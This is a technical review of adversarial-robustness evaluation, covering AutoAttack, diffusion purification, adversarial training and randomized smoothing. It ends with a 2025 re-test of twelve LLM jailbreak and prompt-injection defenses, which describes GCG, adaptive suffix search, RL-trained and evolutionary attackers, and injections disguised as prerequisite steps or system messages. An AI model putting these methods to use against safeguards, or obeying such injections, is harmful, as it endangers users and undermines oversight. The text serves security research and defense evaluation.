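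The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier, because AutoAttack may fail on them without their being robust:

- Classifiers whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as those with thermometer encoding. An attack with BPDA needs a different smooth replacement for each design, which is hard to standardize.
- Randomized classifiers. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisier, and averaging doesn't always solve the problem. The prediction for an image can also change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
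- Classifiers that run an optimization loop on each input, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules exclude some defenses that may be good. Croce and colleagues accept this and say they would rather have reliable scores than a leaderboard open to everyone. They promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types of defense.

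For the models that remain, AutoAttack usually yields nearly the same accuracy as other strong attacks. The top CIFAR-10 entry in early 2021, an adversarially trained network, scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its designers added another attack. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and its organizers invite researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

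But satisfying all three rules doesn't guarantee an accurate score. The k-winners-take-all network satisfied them, and AutoAttack cut its accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.40% just by running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. Tramèr's group had already reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the same defense to 0.16%, using an attack designed for that defense.

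In AutoAttack's own results, Square Attack had beaten the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, which is one of the warning signs from the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. In 2021, the k-winners-take-all network was the only leaderboard entry with this warning.

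### Diffusion purification

Researchers kept proposing defenses outside the rules, and many still reported AutoAttack scores for them. One of the most prominent was DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Like PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, it cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, but it uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

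DiffPure first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the possibly adversarial image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon.$$

The number $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ increases, so a later time means more noise and less of the original image. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models commonly use pixel values from −1 to 1, and on that scale an attacker's budget of 8/255 is about 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attacker can make. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh randomness at each one, and then the classifier labels the result.

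Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of natural and adversarial images closer together. Enough noise would make the two nearly indistinguishable, but it would also erase the object in the picture. The defense therefore depends on an intermediate amount that hides the attacker's small changes and leaves the object recognizable. The proof doesn't guarantee that any particular image will be classified correctly, because two distributions can be close overall while some images within them still fool the classifier.

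To test the defense adaptively, an attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss through all the cleaning steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate result of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Earlier designers of purification defenses had avoided this problem with black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that retraces the path from the cleaned image back to the noisy one and computes the gradient along the way. This method uses a constant amount of memory and in theory gives the correct gradient.

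With these gradients, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) lists DiffPure's robust accuracy as 71.29%. Nie and colleagues had made a serious attempt at an adaptive test and recognized that the attack had to include the whole defense.

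The weak point was the adjoint method, according to Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. A computer can solve the equation only approximately, so the retraced path may differ from the one the image actually took, and the gradient may then point in a poor direction. Lee and Kim used a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. With fewer steps to store, they could backpropagate through the surrogate directly. Its gradient is also only approximate, but it worked much better:

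| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

The two PGD rows use the same kind of attack, so the drop of more than 27 points between them comes from the better gradient. Results for a second defense, SODEF, support this explanation. SODEF is small enough that Lee and Kim could backpropagate through all of it without a surrogate. Without the defense, its classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this by about four points, to 57.76%, when the attacks used adjoint gradients. Accuracy was only 49.28% when they used directly computed gradients, so the defense had actually lowered robust accuracy by about four points.

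It is less clear why PGD beat AutoAttack by almost 17 points when both used the surrogate. Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit randomized defenses, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. They recommend PGD with EOT for defenses of this type.

BPDA was the weakest attack, although it had broken PixelDefend in 2018. It ignores the cleaning step, which is a poor approximation when the defense adds a lot of noise and then rebuilds the image. Designers of other purification defenses had relied on BPDA as their strongest test. One of these defenses, GDMP, fell from 75.59% accuracy under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack, and another, DISCO, fell from 47.18% to 0%.

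DiffPure still had 46.84% accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack, close to that of Mądry's network under AutoAttack. This result undermines the claim that DiffPure is more robust than the best adversarially trained networks, which were already scoring about 66% in 2021. Lee and Kim used 512 test images, and the sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of this size.

Other automated attack frameworks also performed poorly against diffusion purification defenses. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes their failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and proposes an attack built for these defenses.

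### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The same thing happened to a defense with a very different design. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. It also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves some earlier layers' predictions correct. To combine the predictions, it limits how much any one layer can contribute and then takes roughly the median score for each class, so an attacker can't succeed by making one layer extremely confident in the wrong class.

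They reported that, without adversarial training, the network reached robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. They also found that attacks on the network produced changes that looked to people like the target class. This seemed good evidence of real robustness, since the changes that fool an ordinary network usually look like noise.

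A few months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques, known since 2018, cut the tested models' robust accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both. The defense's failure showed that recognizable changes are not a reliable sign of robustness.

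### Newer attacks, and a randomized defense from 2026

Researchers have also tried to improve the standard suite. Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand, while *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles a combination of the same kinds of attack.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack tests a model at only one distortion budget, doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, and can't be adjusted to use less computation or search more thoroughly. They start with a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. For every image, they record the smallest change that any attack found, then use these distances to plot accuracy against the distortion budget, a curve they call the attack frontier. A program then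 builds a smaller ensemble by repeatedly giving extra queries to whichever attack moves the ensemble closest to the frontier per query added.

Scionis and colleagues tested their ensembles on 13 defenses that they had not used to build them. When changes to an image were measured by straight-line distance, an ensemble with 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. When they were measured by the largest change to any single value, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten. The researchers also found that defense rankings depend heavily on how large a change the attack may make. Using a different straight-line limit from RobustBench's usual one moved 17 CIFAR-10 defenses by at least five places.

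The frontier measures how much a small ensemble misses compared with the whole pool, but not how much the whole pool misses. If a new defense masks gradients in a way that defeats every attack in the pool, even an ensemble on the frontier can greatly overestimate robustness.

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) work on a single gradient attack instead and show how cross-entropy can mislead one. For one image, PGD lowered the true class's probability to 30.25%, but the most probable wrong class had only 20.24%, so the attack failed. Another altered version of the image left the true class at 34.74% but raised a wrong class to 57.45%, so it succeeded. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, so it was higher for the failed version (1.196) than for the successful one (1.057). An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore select the failed version. Their attack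 first lowers the true class's probability and then raises that of the most probable wrong class above it.

Randomized defenses remain the hardest case for a standard test. In a recent example, Habibi's group built a network from simulated oscillators, which rotate and pull their neighbours into step. The idea is that the neighbours will correct a small disturbance. The oscillators start in random positions. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It uses neither adversarial training nor purification, and it classifies 86.81% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

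Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy for their defense under AutoAttack-rand at 8/255, compared with the 71.29% they list for DiffPure. Both figures nominally come from the same test, but Lee and Kim's stronger attack had already reduced a DiffPure system's robust accuracy to 46.84%. The five-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the new defense is more robust.

They ran several other checks, with mixed results. Longer PGD attacks did slightly better than shorter ones, as expected, with accuracy falling from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100. The black-box Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks, also as expected, and left accuracy at 81.81%. But another black-box attack, using adversarial images built on an ordinary ResNet-50 without access to the oscillator network, lowered accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than AutoAttack-rand did. Thermometer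 encoding had shown the same warning sign, a black-box attack beating white-box ones, before Athalye's group broke it.

The robustness also depends sharply on the number of dimensions in which each oscillator rotates. Increasing it from two, as in the main version, to four raised accuracy on unaltered images to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators are coupled too tightly for an attacker to move them separately. It may also be that only the two-dimensional version masks its gradients. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right, but the transfer result is a reason to test for masking.

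These results don't show that the defense is broken. Even 70.59% would be high for a network without adversarial training, though Habibi and colleagues say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further. Because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the lower transfer result is a better estimate than the headline figure of 76.63%. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks would give the same number or a lower one.

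## Adversarial training and certified defenses, which kept their claims

Later attacks have lowered the accuracy of adversarial training only a few points below what was reported. No attack can invalidate what a certified defense proves, although the proof may cover less than a reader expects. Both methods depend on a limit to how far the attacker can change the input.

### Training on fresh attacks

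Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss on image $x$ the most. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data $D$. Ordinary training uses the same formula with $\delta$ fixed at zero. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an image is below about 0.69, the true class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

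Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD. On CIFAR-10, they repeated these steps for each small batch of training images:

1. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8 (on the scale of 0 to 255).
2. Take seven PGD steps of size 2 against the network's current weights.
3. Hold the resulting images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
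4. Discard the attacked images and make new ones for the next batch.

The third step might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which image is worst. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it will if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

Making new attacks matters because an adversarial image is fitted to one set of weights. A network trained on a stored set can learn to classify those images while others within the budget still fool it. Training on weak attacks causes a similar problem. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with single-step attacks at the full budget, it overfitted to them and had no robustness to PGD.

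Cascade adversarial training, the other defense whose claim survived the 2018 re-test, comes closer to using a stored set. As Athalye and colleagues describe it, the designers generated adversarial images on one network, added them to the training data, and trained a second network using only single-step attacks. The second network was much less robust than Mądry's, but the gap can't be attributed to the stored images alone, because relying on single-step attacks probably also reduced robustness.

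The method also needs PGD to come close to the worst case. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. The results are evidence but not proof, because there could be altered images with much higher losses that gradient-based searches rarely find.

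The conjecture has held up well for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The 2018 re-test left the network with 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and did not invalidate the paper's claims. AutoAttack later reduced its accuracy to less than two points below the 45.8% they had reported. Their prediction that secure neural networks were "within reach" has held up less well.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

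Later researchers kept the basic method but used more data and computation. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench as of April 2026, at a budget of about 8/255. The last column is the lowest accuracy the leaderboard records under any attack.

| Year | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry's method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
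| 2020 | Extra images and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in seven years, but only about eight of those points came after 2020. The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) still counts adversarial training among the most effective defenses.

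MeanSparse adds an operation to the 2024 network to make it more robust, but an attack that uses BPDA to get around that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. *VanillaBench* names MeanSparse the most robust model because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack.

The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Training it to sort tiny photographs into ten classes took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. That is at least a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, a general language model from 2023, which took about $4\times10^{22}$ operations by the paper's method of estimation. Much of the computation goes to the attacks, since a training step that includes finding a ten-step attack for every image takes about nine times as much as one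 without.

Some of the progress came without using more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, then fitted formulas to predict the loss. The formulas suggested that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same computation, scored about one point higher.

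The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computation. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of these correctly. If they had labelled every other attacked image correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%.

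The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else, and most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what some of these small images depict, and no classifier should be expected to give those images their original label. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

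The ceiling is plausible, but it rests on a small sample of three labellers from the research team. The amount of compute needed to reach it is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. They extrapolate about nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest network and assume no better training method, although they call for one.

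### Lost accuracy and unfamiliar distortions

Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying unaltered images. Mądry's network scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* puts the average drop in accuracy at about 11 points across RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking, and at five to six points for the ten most robust models.

The size of this loss depends on which ordinary network the robust one is compared with. RobustBench lists an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy, only about one point above the 2024 record holder. The ordinary networks in *VanillaBench* are newer and typically score almost 99%. They are the fairer comparison for someone deciding what to deploy, because that person could choose one of them instead.

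Accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images falls on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench entry correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% under attack. *VanillaBench* finds that even the ten most robust CIFAR-100 models lose at least 15 points on unaltered images.

A network may also remain vulnerable to changes unlike those it trained on. Mądry's MNIST network was trained with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Athalye and colleagues cite work showing that training only on attacks that cap the change to any single value gives limited protection against attacks limited by a different distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the leaderboard under several distance measures, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. This figure isn't a fixed property of adversarial training, because it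 depends partly on how large a change the test allows under each measure.

### Randomized smoothing

Attacking a network gives only an upper bound on its robustness, while a certified defense gives a lower bound. Exact proofs are infeasible for large networks, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter built a new classifier whose robustness they could prove without analysing the network inside it (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

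The method, called randomized smoothing, takes an ordinary network $f$ and adds random noise to many copies of the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The notation on the right means that every number in the image gets its own draw of bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose $f$ chooses the most common class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every image within a straight-line distance of

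$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this calculation. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time.

The proof considers the worst possible network. If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross into regions where $f$ gives a different answer. Among all networks that give the top class with probability $p_A$ before the move, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Only the noise along that one direction then matters, and the top class's probability falls to

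$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. The top class is certain to stay ahead as long as the lower bound on its probability exceeds this upper bound. Setting the two bounds equal and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

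$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,\big(1.28-(-1.28)\big) \approx 0.64.$$

Doubling the noise would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but more noise makes the image harder to recognize, which lowers $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues trained $f$ on noisy images to limit this effect, because a network trained only on clean photographs would probably classify noisy ones badly.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower limit for $p_A$, then assumes all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate.

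Averaging gradients over many random draws broke several earlier randomized defenses, but it doesn't help against the certificate, because the proof covers every change within $R$, however the attacker finds it.

### What a certificate covers

A radius of 0.64 rules out any attack that moves the image by less than 0.64, even if the attacker has full access to the weights. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of about 3 steps out of 255 to every color value. Changing every value by 8 steps, the full RobustBench budget, moves the image by about 1.74, well beyond the certified radius. ImageNet photographs contain far more values, so at a common size of 224×224 pixels, changing each one by a single step moves the image by about 1.5.

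In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images was 67%, 57% and 44% respectively. The proof does not cover attacks beyond these distances, which may or may not succeed.

A certificate guarantees only that nearby images get the same answer, which may be wrong. The guarantee also applies to the vote over all possible noise, while a deployed system uses a limited sample and abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the system abstain often by pushing an image close to a tie, even while staying within the certified distance.

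In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used these limits to make misclassified images that come with certificates. Their attack penalizes changes that people tend to notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in colour, rather than limiting the distance from the original. The resulting change is mostly a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can be large in total but hard to see. The attack also averages its loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns most of them to the wrong class.

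With $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Anyone who treated a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy label would therefore have trusted the attacked images more. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where attacked images averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61 at the same noise level, though the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation. The claim that people can't see the changes rests on example images.

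As Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, the certificates are still technically correct, because no image within 0.65 of the attacked one gets a different label. Despite their title, they have not broken the defense under the rule that an attack must stay within the stated threat model. They did refute the assumption that nobody has tampered with a certified input.

They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies a network by calculating, layer by layer, how much each internal value could change if the input changed within a budget. With a budget of 8/255, its smaller CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified and certified about 28% of natural images on average. The networks misclassified about 33% of the attacked images but still certified them.

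A CROWN-IBP network from 2020 is the only entry in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking with a proven robust accuracy. The proven figure is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. No other network's robustness in that ranking is known this precisely, except for a few networks whose accuracy falls to almost zero under attack. But the CROWN-IBP network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is lower than the 2024 record holder's accuracy under attack. RobustBench ranks networks by attack results, so there may be stronger certified networks that it doesn't list.

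For most practical purposes, the 2024 network is probably the better choice, even though its 73.71% is unproven. A proof matters more when a single undetected failure would be very serious and the attacker really can make only small changes.

### Why neither method carries over to text

Both methods start from an original input and a set of permitted changes to it. For images, small pixel changes usually leave the right answer the same, so a distance limit is a reasonable but imperfect way to define that set. Text has no agreed equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning.

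A developer could count changed words instead, and might prove that replacing any three words doesn't change a model's answer. But someone who plants a prompt injection in an email can write the whole email, so that limit doesn't constrain them. A jailbreak often has no harmless original to compare against, because the user writes the whole request and the model should refuse it however it is worded. The noise in randomized smoothing also has no direct counterpart in text, because adding 0.5 to a word is meaningless.

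Even for images, the right limit on a change depends on who might notice it. Zhang and colleagues describe some attacks in which the picture must look ordinary to a user, and others in which a product photograph must not look clearly manipulated to an auditor who inspects it later.

The computation required is a further obstacle. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers working to protect language models already discuss whether making such large models robust is impractical or even futile, given how much computation it takes to make CIFAR-10 networks only moderately robust.

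Developers can still apply the min-max idea to a language model by generating attacks during training and teaching the model to resist them, as some later prompt-injection defenses do. But the inner search has to cover anything an attacker might write, and PGD can't follow a gradient smoothly from one word to another. For text, a low loss on the attacks the search finds is therefore much weaker evidence that the model resists the attacks it misses than it is for images.

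## Twelve language-model defenses re-tested in 2025

By 2025, developers had published many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. Some had tested their defenses only against static attacks, and others had run a standard attack program with little computation and without adapting it to the defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that they had re-tested twelve of these defenses, and that their attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against most of them. The team included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the earlier studies of image defenses. The study appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

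Nasr and colleagues picked the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques, from adding a few sentences to the prompt to retraining the model. As in the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses, the sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate an overall failure rate. They also left out "plan-then-execute" defenses such as CaMeL, so the twelve failures aren't evidence against those. In these defenses, the model settles its list of actions before it reads any untrusted content. An injected instruction can't add an action to that list, so most of the chosen attacks would have failed by design. Nasr and colleagues note that these defenses suit only some tasks and make a system noticeably less useful.

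### Test sets and access

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant with access to tools such as email, a calendar and workplace chat. Each scenario pairs a task from the user with a task from an attacker. The attacker controls some text that the assistant will read, such as a calendar entry, and succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's task, for example by sending an email to a certain address. Nasr's group used 80 scenarios from three of AgentDojo's four settings and left out banking, which they considered less realistic.

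For jailbreaks, the researchers used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests such as how to build a weapon or write a phishing email. A classifier judges whether the model's answer is harmful, which is less clear-cut than checking whether an email was sent. They tested two of the prompt-injection defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, on the test sets that the defenses' designers had used.

One attack used the model's gradients, another mostly used the probabilities the model gave to certain words, and a third needed only the model's outputs. Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attackers' computation, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. They also checked all the attacks by hand to make sure that none had been wrongly scored as a success. This was a risk because one of their programs learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many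 times, and language models tend to copy repeated phrases anyway.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and repeat.

The gradient version is the closest to PGD. Its best-known form is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which looks for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model begin its answer in a chosen way. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used it to make AI agents call a tool of the attacker's choice. They searched for the string $S$ that minimizes

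$$L(S) = -\log P\big(\text{target} \mid I_u,\; I_a + S\big).$$

$I_u$ is the user's instruction, $I_a$ is the attacker's, and the target is the opening of a response that calls the attacker's tool. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce that opening.

Tokens can't change gradually as pixels can, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens that look likely to lower the loss. It then tries a random selection of them and keeps whichever change lowers the loss most. This is slow. Nasr's group note that optimizing a string of 20 tokens takes GCG 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used GCG on only one of the twelve defenses.

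The loop doesn't need gradients. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) wrote a template for the harmful request and added 25 tokens at the end. Their program changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if it made the model more likely to start its answer with a word like "Sure". It tried up to 10,000 changes and restarted up to ten times. They adapted the method to each model but not to each request. For some Claude models, whose token probabilities were unavailable, they instead used a feature that let developers write the start of the model's answer.

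They reported success on all 50 test requests for every model they attacked, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 judged the answers, and they warn that it counted many failed attacks on Claude 2.1 as successes. The models are now old, but the experiment showed early on that a simple attack could work if the attacker tailored it to the target model.

Nasr and colleagues' second version of the attack uses reinforcement learning to train another language model as the attacker. This model has no safety training and receives the methods section of the defense's paper. In each session, it makes five attempts on one test case, and after each attempt it sees the defended system's response and a score. It runs 32 sessions per case, and training then makes it more likely to use the approaches that scored well.

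The third version is an evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts and their results, then writes eight new ones. Another model rates every result from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure would not distinguish near misses from other failures, and the search would be little better than guessing. The program groups attempts by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps the best in each group so that the search doesn't narrow to variations of a single idea. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

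The fourth version used more than 500 people, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes in 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could see the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as it responded to their text, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked.

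### The twelve results

| Type | Defense | Test set | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | Search | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search | over 95% |
| | RPO | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Simple instructions | Reinforcement learning | every tested case |
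| | Meta SecAlign | AgentDojo | Search | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | AgentDojo | Search | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 94% |
| | Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search | 90% |
| | PIGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Text classification | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | AgentDojo | Search | 76%; 95% with full knowledge of the design |

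The results for the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON are for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Defenses that add instructions

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to focus on the trusted part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's request.

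Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user had asked. Reminding the model of the user's request does little to stop this, because the model is still trying to fulfil that request.

RPO defends against jailbreaks by adding text to the prompt that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its designers used an optimization program to find this text and tuned it against known and automatically generated attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past RPO with both reinforcement learning and GCG. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these three defenses and without them.

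Nasr and colleagues say that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompting defenses such as Spotlighting, compared with over 95% for their search. In their detailed results, however, the 1% is for Spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the weak test gave little reason to think the defense was helping much there.

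### Defenses that train on known attacks

StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt, marked off by reserved tokens, and trains the model to obey only the first part. Meta SecAlign goes further and trains on pairs of good and bad answers. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes the method, the designers take an ordinary instruction with its data and insert an instruction from another example at a random position in the data. The model's own answer to the real instruction becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, and its answer to the inserted one becomes the rejected answer $y_l$. Training then lowers the loss

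$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the injection, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the training signal. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It is computed only on the injections in the training set, so how the model responds to an unfamiliar one depends on how well the training generalizes.

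The training behind these defenses did not generalize well enough. Most of the successful reinforcement-learning attacks on them imitated messages from the system, which the models had learned to treat as trustworthy. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench test.

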